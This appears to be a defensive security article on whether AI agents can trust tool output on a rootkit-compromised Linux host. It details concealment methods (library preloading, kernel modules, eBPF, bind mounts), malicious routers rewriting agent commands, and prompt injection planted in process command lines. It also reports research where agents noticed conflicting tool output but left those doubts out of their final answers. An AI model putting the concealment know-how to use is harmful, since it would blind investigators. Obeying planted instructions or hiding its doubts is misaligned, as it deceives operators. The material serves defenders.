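# Can an AI agent trust operating-system tools on a compromised host?

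## What an agent sees when it runs a command

An AI agent is a language model that chooses commands and reads their results over many steps until it reaches an answer. A security team can give the agent a shell, a text interface for operating a computer, and ask it to find out what has gone wrong on a physical or virtual machine, called the host. A host is compromised when an intruder can run code on it, in the worst case with full rights over the system. All the agent's information about the host comes from text that the host's own programs produce, and the intruder may have altered those programs.

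Defences for agents often assume that the host is not compromised. Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, built a filter that checks each operation an agent's tools attempt before the operating system carries it out. The filter cut the success rate of 340 test attacks from 99.41% to 10.59%. They assume that the operating system's core and the installed system tools are trustworthy. The filter receives its events from that core, so the result does not apply to a machine whose core an intruder has altered. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another defence, assumes that all retrieved content reaches the agent without tampering.

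### The path of one command

An operating system has two parts, the kernel and user space. The kernel controls files, processes (running programs) and network access. User space is everything that runs outside the kernel, including shells, commands and the code libraries they share. To list a directory or open a connection, a program in user space has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

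An agent investigating a Linux server would usually run the command ps to list its processes. According to *Bash tool*, Anthropic's documentation of the shell tool for the Claude models, the model names the command in a structured block in its reply, and an application under the developer's control, called the harness, runs it. *AGATE* (2026) says the harness registers tools, assembles the model's context, dispatches calls and handles approvals. Every action that starts with the model and affects the host passes through the harness, but the programs a command starts can have further effects that the harness does not observe.

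The harness writes the command to a shell. The shell works out which program ps refers to by checking for aliases and then searching a list of directories held in an environment variable. In Anthropic's design, one shell runs for the whole session, so a changed variable affects every later command.

Next the kernel starts the program file, and a loader attaches the shared libraries it needs. Much of the work of listing processes happens in library code. The code in Debian's *readproc.c* opens the /proc directory and keeps the entries whose names begin with a digit from 1 to 9. For each, it reads a file named stat, then others depending on the columns the user wants, such as cmdline for the command line. If stat is unreadable, the code skips the process without a message. This is sensible because processes often exit between the listing and the reading, but it also means the output doesn't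 show that a process is missing. A comment in the same file justifies the size of a lookup table by saying "we trust the kernel to use ASCII names".

*The /proc Filesystem* (Bowden, Bauer and colleagues, 1999) describes /proc as an interface to the kernel's internal data structures, with one subdirectory for each running process, and confirms that ps takes its information from there. Nothing in /proc is stored on a disk. The kernel generates the listing when a program requests it through the getdents system call. The Linux manual page *proc(5)* notes that ls uses the same call, so an agent that runs ls on /proc to double-check ps is relying on the same source and the same system call.

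The reply then travels back up. The library fills in its records, ps formats them as lines of text, and the harness collects the lines, merges in any error messages and may shorten the result. Anthropic's sample code keeps the first 100 lines and adds a note about the cut. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that the harness in OpenAI's Codex appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

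*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) describes this loop with three formulas. The harness builds a context c = φ(τ, ρ) from the interaction history τ and any stored files ρ. The model samples an output y from the distribution M(· | c), and the harness converts y into an action a = ψ(y, τ, ρ). The host's state enters only through τ and ρ. If a clean host and a compromised host return the same string for `ps`, and everything else is equal, then c is identical in both cases, and so are the model's probabilities for its next output. Even a very capable model therefore cannot tell the hosts apart by reasoning about that string alone. It needs another observation that would differ between them.

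### Four levels of control

A rootkit is software that conceals an intruder's processes, files or connections. According to *Rootkit*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, it does this by intercepting or modifying the operating-system calls that supply information about the system. How much of the path an intruder can falsify depends on the intruder's rights.

An intruder who can run code under one ordinary user account can change that account's shell settings and environment, and so change which program the command ps runs or which libraries it loads. According to *Unmasking the unseen*, the earliest Linux rootkits also needed no kernel rights and changed the output of ps, ls and netstat by injecting a library into legitimate programs. An intruder confined to one account can mislead the agent this way only if the agent runs its commands under that account.

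An administrator (root, on Linux) controls the files and settings of the whole system. An intruder with these rights can replace the ps program, or the library it relies on, for every account. A clean copy of ps with its own libraries would still give accurate results, because the kernel is sound. But an intruder with administrator rights can often gain kernel rights easily. Wake's *Investigating AI Tools and Modern Linux Intrusions* describes how attackers poisoned more than 1,500 packages in the Arch User Repository, a collection of community-maintained software, in June 2026. Where the malware gained root, it installed a kernel-level rootkit to hide its tracks. An investigator who finds signs of root access therefore has to allow for an altered kernel as well.

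An intruder who controls the kernel can falsify the results of system calls, so that even an unmodified ps prints a false list of processes. *RealmEye* (2026) reports a test with Diamorphine, an open-source rootkit that filters directory listings of /proc. The hidden process disappeared from ps, but the kernel kept scheduling it. The kernel's process list, read from outside the virtual machine, still included the process, and on a clean kernel this list matched ps exactly. A fresh copy of ps would not have helped, because everything above the kernel was working properly. *SeqShield* (Ghodeshwar et al., 2026) describes a later generation of rootkits that edit the kernel's own records, so a list read from outside could also be wrong.

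An intruder can work below the kernel, in the hypervisor, which runs virtual machines, or in the firmware, the built-in code that starts before the operating system. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024), a study of anti-cheat software for games, describes rootkits at both levels. Some start before the operating system and run it as a virtual machine that appears to function normally. Others sit in firmware and survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. At either level, an intruder can feed false data to an intact kernel.

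| Part of the path | What it contributes | Least control an intruder needs to alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Carries the command to the shell and the text back to the model | Ordinary user, if the harness runs on the host under that user's account |
| Shell | Finds the program that the name ps refers to and supplies its environment | Ordinary user, for that user's sessions |
| Program file | Selects and formats the columns | Administrator |
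| Shared library | Reads /proc and assembles the records | Ordinary user, for programs started from that account; administrator, for all |
| Kernel | Generates the contents of /proc | Kernel |
| Hypervisor and firmware | Start the kernel and provide its memory and devices | Below the kernel |

### Where the harness runs

The first row of the table depends on a choice the operator makes before the investigation starts. Codex CLI is a harness that runs on the user's own computer. According to Bolin, it executes commands locally and can read the model's instructions and the address of the model's service from settings in the user's home directory. On a compromised host, an intruder with only that user's rights could rewrite the instructions, redirect the traffic or edit a saved record of the session.

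Redirected traffic is dangerous because the model's requests pass through it. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined routers, services that sit between a harness and the company that runs the model. A router can read the whole exchange in plain text. It can replace the shell command in the model's reply with another in valid format, and the harness will run the replacement because it can't detect the change. All four classes of attack they tested succeeded against an ordinary router. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) distinguishes changes to what an agent sends to its tools from changes to what it gets back, and 81.9% of the attacks in its main dataset combined the two. Those attacks concern tool servers, not rootkits, so we can't infer from the figure how intruders on a host behave. But intruders who can reach the harness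 could also combine the two, by running a harmless command in place of the one the model requested and returning the output that the requested command should have produced.

The alternative is to keep the harness on a clean machine and connect to the suspect host from there. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a commercial service with this layout. The company's engineers first put the harness, the session log and the code execution in a single container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container crashed, the session was lost, and code written by the model ran beside the credentials. The engineers then moved out the harness and the log, to which the harness can only append, and reduced each tool to one interface, execute(name, input) → string. They did this to improve reliability and protect credentials, but the separation also helps an investigator, because an intruder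 on the host can no longer alter the model's requests before they arrive or rewrite the transcript afterwards. This holds only if the connection between the clean machine and the model is secure, since a malicious router threatens a clean machine just as much.

A compromised host can still receive the command ps, run something else and send back any text the intruder chooses. The log on the clean machine would then accurately record what the agent requested and what text came back, but it would be no evidence of what the host executed. Anthropic's engineers note that the same interface would work for a container, a phone or a Pokémon emulator. Similarly, a string from a rootkit looks like a string from a healthy kernel, so the agent cannot tell them apart by the form of the reply.

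### False output, hostile instructions and honest errors

False output is one of three faults that can lead an agent to a bad conclusion from a tool's result, and each needs a different remedy. False output misstates the condition of the host, either through fabricated information, such as an invented version number for a program, or through an omission, such as a process list with one line missing. The remedy is to get the same fact from another source.

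Accurate output can contain hostile instructions. Whoever starts a process chooses its command line, so an intruder could include a sentence telling AI agents that the incident is closed. If ps prints that sentence, ps has worked correctly, but the model may treat the sentence as an order (prompt injection). *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to keep directives apart from data. It assigns other primary causes to abnormal perception and to failures in calling tools. Checking a second source would help little, because it would confirm that the process exists and has that command line.

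A command can fail without any deceit because it does not exist, the agent lacks permission, or the program hangs until the harness stops it. Anthropic recommends that the harness label such failures as errors when it returns them. Whether an error message is reliable depends on its source. A timeout notice comes from the harness and is reliable if the harness runs on a clean machine. "Permission denied" comes from the host, and an intruder can forge it to keep an agent out of a directory.

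Some harmless failures produce no error message, and these are the easiest to mistake for a rootkit. Linux has a privacy setting, hidepid, that makes other users' processes invisible in /proc. According to the manual page, someone can still learn that a hidden process exists by other means, such as testing its number with the kill command. An agent that compares the result of that test with the output of ps will find a process that ps omits, as it would on a host with a rootkit. Debian's library leaves out the kernel's own threads if a certain environment variable is set. A harness that cuts long output without a note also leaves out lines, even when the machine is clean. An agent should rule out these causes before it reports concealment.

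### The rule for human responders

People who investigate break-ins faced the problem of false output long before language models existed. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) warns, "Don't trust the programs on the system." The document is RFC 3227, part of the series in which internet engineers publish standards and recommended practice. It advises responders to prepare tools, including a program for examining processes, in advance on read-only media such as a CD. The tools should be statically linked, meaning that they contain their own library code and don't use the host's libraries.

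Using clean tools replaces the program file and shared library that ps normally relies on, but leaves the kernel in place. Brezinski and Killalea warn that rootkits may arrive as kernel modules, so even clean tools might not give a full picture. Wake repeated the old rule in 2026 with newer examples, advising investigators not to take the output of ps, ls or ss (which lists connections) at face value. Investigators still need to use the live system, because the process table is near the top of the RFC's list of evidence that disappears quickly. Brezinski and Killalea tell responders not to shut a machine down before they have finished collecting evidence.

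The rule applies to models as well as people, but an agent with a plain shell breaks it by default. The agent runs `ps` by name alone, and the host's shell determines which program that name runs. The usual safety checks do not catch this. Anthropic's sample allowlist approves commands by name, so it allows `ls` no matter which file the host runs under that name. Anthropic describes the check as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and recommends isolation as the real control. The operator has to supply clean tools and configure the harness to call them by their full paths.

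Brezinski and Killalea recommend collecting evidence first and analyzing it later, with as few decisions as possible during collection. An agent mixes the two, because the model uses the output of earlier commands to choose the next one. A false process list early in the investigation can therefore lead it to skip a directory it should have opened later. An operator can restore the recommended order by running a fixed script that collects a standard set of evidence before the model reads any of it.

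Records need more care when an agent runs the commands than when a human does. The RFC recommends keeping an automatic transcript away from the media under investigation and using methods that others can reproduce, because a responder may have to testify years later. A harness on a clean machine can easily keep such a transcript, but Anthropic's sample logging code saves only the first 200 characters of each output, which is a few lines of a process list. Because a model samples its replies, an agent may also choose different commands on a second run. A reviewer can check the complete log of commands and outputs, along with the identity of the tools that produced them, but the agent's own summary is a poor substitute for these records.

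A human responder who distrusts what the screen shows can also remove the disk, check traffic at the network switch, or phone the person who installed the server. An agent has only the tools its harness provides. If all of them run on the suspect host, the agent can follow the rule only as far as the kernel, and an intruder who controls the kernel controls everything the agent reads.

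## Locating the layer that falsifies output

Suppose an intruder has installed a cryptocurrency miner on a Linux server. The miner runs as process 4242 from a program file in `/opt/cache` and keeps one outbound connection open to a mining pool, a server that distributes work among many miners. On an intact system, `ps` lists process 4242, `ls /opt/cache` lists the file, and `ss` lists the connection. To hide the miner, the intruder has to remove all three traces. Both `ps` and `ls` depend on directory listings, while `ss` gets its information from the kernel through a separate interface. Most techniques therefore hide some traces and miss others, and the traces that remain help an investigator work out which layer the intruder altered.

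A disguise can mislead an investigator without making any output false. Group-IB, a security company, describes a miner with an option to take the name of a legitimate process such as "ssh". An unaltered ps would accurately print the misleading name. Intruders can also combine a disguise with false output. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* (2026) documents mining malware on image-generation servers. The malware imitates the kernel's own threads and includes a rootkit in the form of a library that loads before the others. This rootkit method and the other techniques below make the output itself false.

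### Replaced programs and altered search paths

The simplest technique changes which program the name ps refers to. The shell runs the first match in its list of directories, so an intruder can put a file named ps in a directory near the front of that list. This substitute runs the real ps, removes the line for process 4242 from the output and prints the rest. The columns and spacing are correct because the real ps produced them. A shell alias can do the same without a new program file.

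An intruder with administrator rights can overwrite the real ps, and then calling it by its full path doesn't help. Either way, the intruder must supply a fake version of each command. If they replace ps and ls but not ss, ss still shows the connection to the mining pool. A short Python script that lists /proc would also find process 4242.

### Libraries that load first

Altering a shared library is more efficient, because many programs use the same one. On Linux, an administrator can name a library that the loader loads into every dynamically linked program before any other. An environment variable does the same for programs started from one session. If two libraries contain a function with the same name, the program uses the one that loaded first, so the intruder's library supplies its own version of the function that reads directories. That version calls the genuine function, drops the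 entry for process 4242 and returns the rest. This affects ps, ls and every other program that lists directories through the shared library. A statically linked program is unaffected because it never loads the intruder's library.

TrendAI, a security company, analyzed an older miner that used this method. Once installed, the rootkit library hid every process named "kworkerds" from htop, an interactive process viewer. The computer's processor use stayed at its maximum because the hidden processes were still running.

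Synacktiv's *LinkPro* describes a more thorough library, used by a backdoor that the French security company found while investigating a break-in. The library hides files with certain keywords in their names and processes with any of those keywords in their command lines. When a program opens the files under /proc/net that list connections, the library removes every line containing port 2233, which LinkPro uses. If a program tries to open the configuration file that names the library, it gets a "No such file" error.

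Synacktiv demonstrated a gap in this concealment. The older netstat command omitted port 2233 because it reads the files under /proc/net. The ss command does not read those files, so it displayed the port. However, it could not name the process using the port, because ss finds a connection's owner by searching /proc, and the library filters that search.

In the running example, an agent would see a mining pool connection with no owner listed. It could easily attribute the missing owner to permissions, since ss also omits the owner when an ordinary user inspects another user's process. LinkPro's library also intercepts the function that sends signals to processes and skips the call if the target is the backdoor. Using kill to check whether a process exists is therefore unreliable when the shell has loaded this library.

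### Kernel modules that filter results

A kernel module is code, often a device driver, that an administrator can add to a running kernel, where it runs with the same privileges as the rest of the kernel. A malicious module can intercept the system call that lists a directory. When a program lists /proc, the kernel produces the full list, the module removes the entry for process 4242, and the program receives the shorter list. A statically linked ps makes the same system call, so it also receives the shorter list, as the earlier test with the Diamorphine rootkit illustrates.

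A filter on directory listings may not affect other requests. If a program opens the file /proc/4242/stat directly, the kernel looks up process number 4242 and returns the process's details. An intruder can block this request too, but needs another filter to do it. The investigator has to know the process number or try many numbers.

Network connections are harder to hide because netstat and ss retrieve them in different ways. VoidLink, a Linux malware framework that Check Point first documented in January 2026, handles the two commands separately. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyzes leaked source code, compiled modules and installation scripts for the framework's rootkit. The code spans at least four generations and covers systems from CentOS 7 to Ubuntu 22.04.

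VoidLink's kernel module hides processes, files and the connections that netstat would print. The kernel writes the text for netstat one line per connection and counts how much it has written. After the kernel writes a line for a hidden port, the module resets the count to its earlier value, which erases the line. Resetting the count does not affect ss, which receives binary records through Netlink, an interface for messages between the kernel and programs.

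The developers first tried to suppress individual records inside the kernel, but this made the kernel unstable. Elastic found ten successive attempts at a replacement. The version the developers adopted uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel, to change the reply after the kernel has delivered it to ss.

The change exploits how programs read a list of records. Each record states its own length, and the program skips forward by that amount to find the next one. Synacktiv illustrates the method with a directory listing, and LinkPro also uses it on directory listings. Suppose file A's record is 24 bytes long and the next record, for a hidden file, is 32. The rootkit changes the length in A's record to 24 + 32 = 56. The program then skips from A's record to whatever follows the hidden one. The hidden record is still in memory, but the program treats it as part of A's record.

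The code that Elastic published examines at most 32 records in each reply, and it can hide a connection only by enlarging an earlier record. The miner's connection would therefore remain visible if it came first, but an agent should not count on this because the order of the records is a matter of chance.

VoidLink's operator can choose which processes and ports to hide when loading the module. The operator can also change the set of hidden processes during an investigation by sending the rootkit commands in network packets that resemble ordinary ping requests. If process 4242 appears in one run of ps and is missing from the next, the miner may have exited, or the operator may have hidden it in between. The list of loaded modules is little help, because VoidLink removes its own entry. Some versions also use a name that suggests a memory-encryption driver for AMD processors.

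Elastic infers from server addresses and start-up scripts in the leaked files that intruders had used VoidLink against real targets, but the files do not show how many. According to Elastic's summary of Check Point's research, one developer built the framework in under a week, almost entirely with AI assistance, and comments in the rootkit's code support that account. If new rootkits take this little effort to write, an agent that searches a host for the names of known ones will miss many.

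### eBPF programs without a module

An intruder can also filter results with eBPF alone. Administrators and security products use eBPF to monitor a system by attaching a small program to a kernel event, such as the end of a system call. The program runs whenever the event occurs, and some eBPF functions let it write to the memory of the process that made the call. When ps lists /proc, the kernel delivers a complete list, and the intruder's eBPF program alters it before ps reads it. This also works against a statically linked ps.

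By default, LinkPro uses an eBPF component. It installs a preloaded library only if that component fails to load or the operator has turned it off. The component hides up to ten processes from directory listings, along with files whose names contain certain keywords. It also hides LinkPro's eBPF programs from bpftool, the usual command for listing such programs.

A component that works at a deeper level does not always hide more. The hooks that Synacktiv lists for LinkPro's eBPF concealment component act on directory listings and on queries about eBPF programs. The library removes lines from /proc/net, but none of these hooks do. The eBPF component deceives statically linked programs, which the library cannot reach, but apparently only the library falsifies netstat's output.

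The malware in the Arch Linux attack of June 2026 covered both. Sonatype, whose researchers uncovered the campaign on 11 June, describes it in *Atomic Arch* (2026). When a volunteer abandons a package in the Arch User Repository, another user can ask to take it over. The attackers adopted abandoned packages and changed their build instructions so that anyone who installed or updated one also downloaded a malicious package from npm, a registry of JavaScript software. The npm package ran a Linux program that looked for passwords, access tokens and browser cookies. A second wave followed on 12 June.

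The Linux program contained an eBPF rootkit. A malware analyst who publishes as sha0coder extracted it and found filters for directory listings, the files under /proc/net and the Netlink replies that ss reads. If the attackers had used it to hide the miner in the running example, all three traces would have disappeared from the output of ps, ls and ss, and netstat would also have omitted the connection.

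Sonatype and sha0coder both examined the program's code without letting it run on a real system, so their findings establish what it could hide but not what it hid on any particular host. Sha0coder used an AI agent connected to an emulator and a reverse-engineering tool. The malware could not falsify the agent's tool output because it never ran on the machine that produced it.

Sonatype estimated that some 1,500 packages were affected, a figure also reported by FOSS Force (2026), a news site for open-source software. This is a count of packages, not infected computers, and the rootkit was probably active on only some of the infected computers. The Hacker News (2026) points out that early reports exaggerated the rootkit's role, because it loads only if the malware already has root rights and the necessary capability. Without them, the malware steals credentials but stays visible in ps. But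 many hosts may have met this condition, because Arch's package manager runs installation scripts as root.

Arch Linux's notice, *Active AUR malicious packages incident*, tells users to review changes to build and installation scripts but does not mention a rootkit. Someone who read only this notice might remove the package and assume the machine was clean. As The Hacker News explains, a package manager can delete the files it knows about, but it cannot prove that a machine is clean after a rootkit has run. FOSS Force quotes Arch packager Jonathan Grotelüschen as saying that the project had deleted all the malicious changes it knew of. This made the repository safer but did not clean computers that had already installed the packages.

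It did not end the attacks on the repository either. In *Fake Arch Linux AUR packages exploit typos to run malware*, Markovic (2026) reported in October that attackers had uploaded lookalikes of yay and paru, two popular tools for installing packages from the repository. A user who mistyped either name could end up running malware with root privileges.

### Edited process records

A filter changes copies of the kernel's information and leaves the original records correct, but an intruder who controls the kernel can change those records too. Linux uses one set of records to find a process by its number and others to decide which process runs next. If the intruder removes the miner, process 4242, from only the first set, the miner keeps running but is missing from every listing of /proc. Opening /proc/4242/stat directly also fails, with the same error as for a process that does not exist.

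This technique is risky for the intruder because other parts of the kernel rely on the records agreeing, and a mistake can crash the machine. It also hides only the process, so ls still lists the file and ss still prints the connection, though without an owner. To hide the file and connection, the intruder has to add filters like the ones VoidLink uses.

### Namespaces and bind mounts

An intruder with administrator rights can produce a misleading view of the system without altering any program, library or kernel code. Linux namespaces, which containers depend on, give a group of processes their own view of part of the system. In a process namespace, programs see only the processes in that namespace and in any namespaces created inside it, and process IDs start again from 1. A mount namespace gives programs their own arrangement of directories.

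The intruder could arrange for the agent's login shell to start in new namespaces while the miner runs outside them. Every command would then work properly but report only on what is visible from those namespaces, so even a statically linked ps would omit the miner. PID 4242 might not exist in the agent's namespace, or it might belong to a harmless process. The same thing happens without an intruder whenever a harness runs an agent's commands in a container, so an operator needs to know which view the agent has before judging what is missing from it.

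A bind mount makes a directory appear at a second location, where it covers whatever was there before. An intruder can use one to cover /proc/4242 with an empty directory. ls still shows 4242 in /proc, but ps cannot open the stat file inside. As the previous section explained, Debian's library skips such a process without a message. Covering /opt/cache the same way would hide the miner's file, but the connection would stay visible in ss.

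Bind mounts have many legitimate uses and some other malicious ones. In the LinkPro case, the intruders used one to mount the host's whole file system inside their container, which gave them access to the host's files and those of other containers.

### Tampering below the kernel

A hypervisor controls the memory of the virtual machines it runs, so an intruder who controls the hypervisor can wait until an intact kernel has prepared its list of processes and then change the list in memory. All the software inside the virtual machine would pass inspection, because none of it has been changed. Altered firmware can instead insert a filter into the kernel as the kernel loads.

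The intruder could also run the miner outside the virtual machine, as a separate program under the hypervisor. The operating system inside the virtual machine would then have no process 4242 and no miner file or connection to report. An accurate ps would omit the miner because this kernel does not manage it. The remaining signs would be slower performance, higher power use and network traffic from the physical machine.

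### The miner under each technique

The table below shows the results of five observations of the miner under each technique. It assumes the agent has root rights, the intruder uses one technique at a time, and ss runs with the option that names the owner of each connection. The static program is a trusted copy of ps that contains its own library code. The direct read opens the miner's stat file in /proc by number, without listing /proc first. The entries follow from the routes described above, and the reports on LinkPro and VoidLink confirm the difference between ss and commands that read /proc.

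| Technique | ps | ls /opt/cache | ss | Static program | Direct read of /proc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact host) | Process 4242 | File | Connection and owner | Process 4242 | Details of 4242 |
| Replaced ps, ls and ss, or altered search path | No process | No file | No connection | Process 4242 | Details of 4242 |
| Preloaded library that filters listings | No process | No file | Connection, no owner | Process 4242 | Details of 4242 |
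| Kernel module that filters listings | No process | No file | Connection, no owner, unless a second filter covers ss | No process | Details of 4242, unless the module blocks them |
| eBPF program like the one in the Arch attack | No process | No file | No connection | No process | Details of 4242 |
| Edited process records | No process | File | Connection, no owner | No process | Error: no such file |
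| Agent's shell in separate process and mount namespaces | No process | No file, if the new view omits it | Connection, no owner | No process | Error, or details of another process |
| Empty directory mounted over /proc/4242 | No process | File | Connection, no owner | No process | Error: no such file |
| Tampering below the kernel | Whatever the intruder chooses | Whatever the intruder chooses | Whatever the intruder chooses | Whatever the intruder chooses | Whatever the intruder chooses |
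| Altered NVIDIA library only | Process 4242 | File | Connection and owner | Process 4242 | Details of 4242 |

The static program distinguishes techniques that work in user space from most of the others. If it lists process 4242 and the host's own ps does not, the intruder has probably altered a program, a search path or a library. If both omit the process but a direct read finds it, something in the kernel is filtering the listings. If the direct read also fails but ss still prints a connection with no owning process, the cause could be edited records, a namespace or a bind mount.

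A disagreement between two observations is evidence of concealment once the investigator has ruled out harmless causes. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the host is clean, because an intruder can combine techniques until all five observations omit the miner. VoidLink combines two techniques for this reason.

### False readings from a vendor's library

In the last row of the table, every core command gives a correct result, but the agent can still be wrong about the miner. The row describes SANSAR, a set of mining tools that Elastic Security Labs observed in late October 2026 and described in November. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) reports Elastic's findings. The attackers got in through an exposed component of Ray, a system for distributing computing jobs across machines. They ran nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command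 for monitoring its graphics processors (GPUs), to see what hardware was available. After gaining root, they installed miners for ordinary processors and GPUs.

They also installed a modified wrapper for the NVIDIA Management Library, which supplies readings to nvidia-smi and other monitoring tools. The wrapper filters process information and reports GPU use as 0%. It replaces the temperature with a random value between 36 and 46 degrees Celsius and the power draw with one between 100 and 200 watts. The older miner that TrendAI studied was invisible in the process list but could be detected from the load on the machine. SANSAR's wrapper falsifies the load readings as well.

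SANSAR also interfered with the core commands through a kernel module, acpi_thermal_mgr, which hid processes, directories and lists of connections. The attackers added the module to the image that Linux loads into memory early in start-up, so it could return after a restart. On a host with the attackers' full set of tools, the output of ps and ss could therefore be false, as well as that of nvidia-smi. But the NVIDIA wrapper is a separate user-space component, and an intruder could install it without the kernel module. It would then falsify the GPU readings while ps, ls and ss remained accurate.

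An agent could go wrong in such a case even after careful checks. Suppose it confirms that ps and its libraries are genuine, and ps lists process 4242 under a name that suggests a routine computing job. The agent then runs nvidia-smi to see whether the process is using the GPUs. The output doesn't list the process and shows 0% use at a normal temperature, so the agent could reasonably conclude that process 4242 is idle and move on. A trusted copy of ps would not correct the mistake, because ps does not measure GPU use.

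A second monitoring tool might not correct the false reading either. Many programs that display GPU readings get them from the same NVIDIA library, so a dashboard and nvidia-smi could show the same false value. The same problem can arise with any tool that reports on a disk array, a network card or a backup system through the vendor's own library. The operator has to establish where each tool gets its readings before the agent counts two of them as separate evidence, or use a measurement from outside the host, such as the power drawn at the server's socket.

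## Predicting what an agent does with false output

A rootkit that hides process 4242 from ps succeeds only if the investigator concludes that the process does not exist. Nobody seems to have published a test that puts an AI agent on a host with a working rootkit and measures how often it draws that conclusion. The nearest test of incident response is *SecRespond* (2026), which gives agents a read-only copy of a compromised server's disk and the alerts from its security software. The agents examine the copy on a separate machine, so no rootkit is running to falsify what they read. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a system that tracks which processes and files an agent touches, excludes the case by assuming a trustworthy kernel, as AgentBouncer does.

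Any prediction of how an agent will respond to false output rests on indirect evidence. Researchers have fed agents false search results, wrong calculations and truncated data. They have also observed attacking agents inside honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to look real.

### Wrong values from ordinary tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models with three tools: a web search, a code executor and a sub-agent (a second language model that summarizes documents for the first). For each tool, they took correct output and changed only the part that affected the answer.

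The search task had 418 factual questions and three kinds of false answer. When asked who is chancellor of Germany, the agent might see results altered to name Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor; "11", the answer to a different question; or "Teslan Fengrave", who does not exist. Another model rewrote the surrounding text to fit the false answer. For the sub-agent, the researchers replaced one main claim in a five-sentence summary. For example, they changed a summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind current language models, so that it described the design as using convolution instead of attention.

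The code executor worked on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each correct result by r = 1 + p/100, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign. In the milder condition, p was between 1 and 100. If the correct result was 120 and p was 25, the agent could receive 150, 96, −150 or −96.

Yang and colleagues report two measures. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contains the false content, counting only runs in which that content reached the agent. The override rate is the same share, restricted to items that the model answers correctly without a tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate is the better measure of misplaced trust, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to use the tool's.

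| Tool | Adoption of a plausible error | Adoption in a second condition | Override by a plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated answer) | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 27.3% (false claim added, true claims kept) | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 24.5% (much larger numerical error) | 33.5% |

Each of the 14 models failed to resist false output from at least one of the three tools. Four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems on their own, but when the executor returned a wrong number, they repeated it on about half or more of the problems they could solve. All 14 models could identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after receiving altered search results.

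Harder tasks did not make the agents more careful. When a sub-agent answered questions about long documents, adoption of false answers reached 94.7%. In tasks that combined a lookup with a calculation, accuracy fell from above 98% with correct returns to between 19.8% and 26.2% when both returns were false.

Most of the 14 were small or medium-sized models. The researchers also gave some of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted the plausible false answer about half the time, and it replaced 33.3% to 40.0% of the correct answers they had given without a tool. Larger models generally did better in the main experiment too, though not with every tool.

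### Doubts that stay out of the report

An operator who reads only an agent's conclusions depends on the agent to mention its doubts. In search and arithmetic runs where agents adopted a false value, only 4.2% of final answers contained a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, supplied most of these warnings, and without that model the figure falls to 1.5%.

The agents had often noticed a problem. They made more tool calls when the tools returned false output, especially with the code executor. For two Qwen models, Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning before each answer. In the arithmetic runs where these models gave the false number, the reasoning contained a mention of a conflict 87.9% of the time for the smaller model and 96.0% for the larger. It included the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2% of those runs, respectively. Mentions of conflicts were far less common for GPT models,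 but their developer releases only summaries of the reasoning, so the figures are not comparable. An operator who can obtain the reasoning text should keep it with the report, because the agent may reach a confident conclusion after raising many objections in its reasoning.

Six of the models adopted false arithmetic output in 40.2% of runs when it came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the same output arrived in a message from the user. The source made little difference for search results (75.4% from the tool and 77.4% from the user) or summaries (39.0% and 36.7%). The conditions also differed in which tools the model could use and how the exchange ran, so the label "user" may not have caused the drop for arithmetic. A likely explanation is that the models redid the arithmetic themselves. No model can recompute a server's process list, so pasting the output of ps into the conversation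 is unlikely to bring a similar benefit.

Yang and colleagues then tried to reduce adoption. They wrote three instructions and tested each on six models:

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare returns with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Check conflicting returns with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

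When the tools returned correct output, the first instruction reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% for search and from 68.1% to 63.7% for the sub-agent. The second instruction largely preserved accuracy, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. On a compromised host, it helps only if at least one of the additional calls bypasses the altered kernel.

Reliability labels had a small effect on whether the models adopted false search results. The researchers attached a rating to the results and told the models to take it into account. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "Low", 74.9% with "High" and 75.4% with no label. An operator who marks a suspect host's output as unreliable gives the agent useful information, but can't assume that the agent will act on it.

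Retraining did little better. The most consistent method trained a model to prefer answers not based on false output over answers based on it. All three models tested then adopted false output less often. The largest drop was from 83.1% to 78.4%, and that model's accuracy with correct output also fell by 1.7 points. Other training methods raised adoption in some models. These were modest experiments on open models, so a developer with more data might achieve more.

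### False results compared with no results

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests when it isn't by comparing three versions of an agent with the same prompt, permitted actions and settings. Searches returned faithful evidence in the first version, misleading evidence in the second, and no evidence in the third, which left the agent to answer from its own knowledge.

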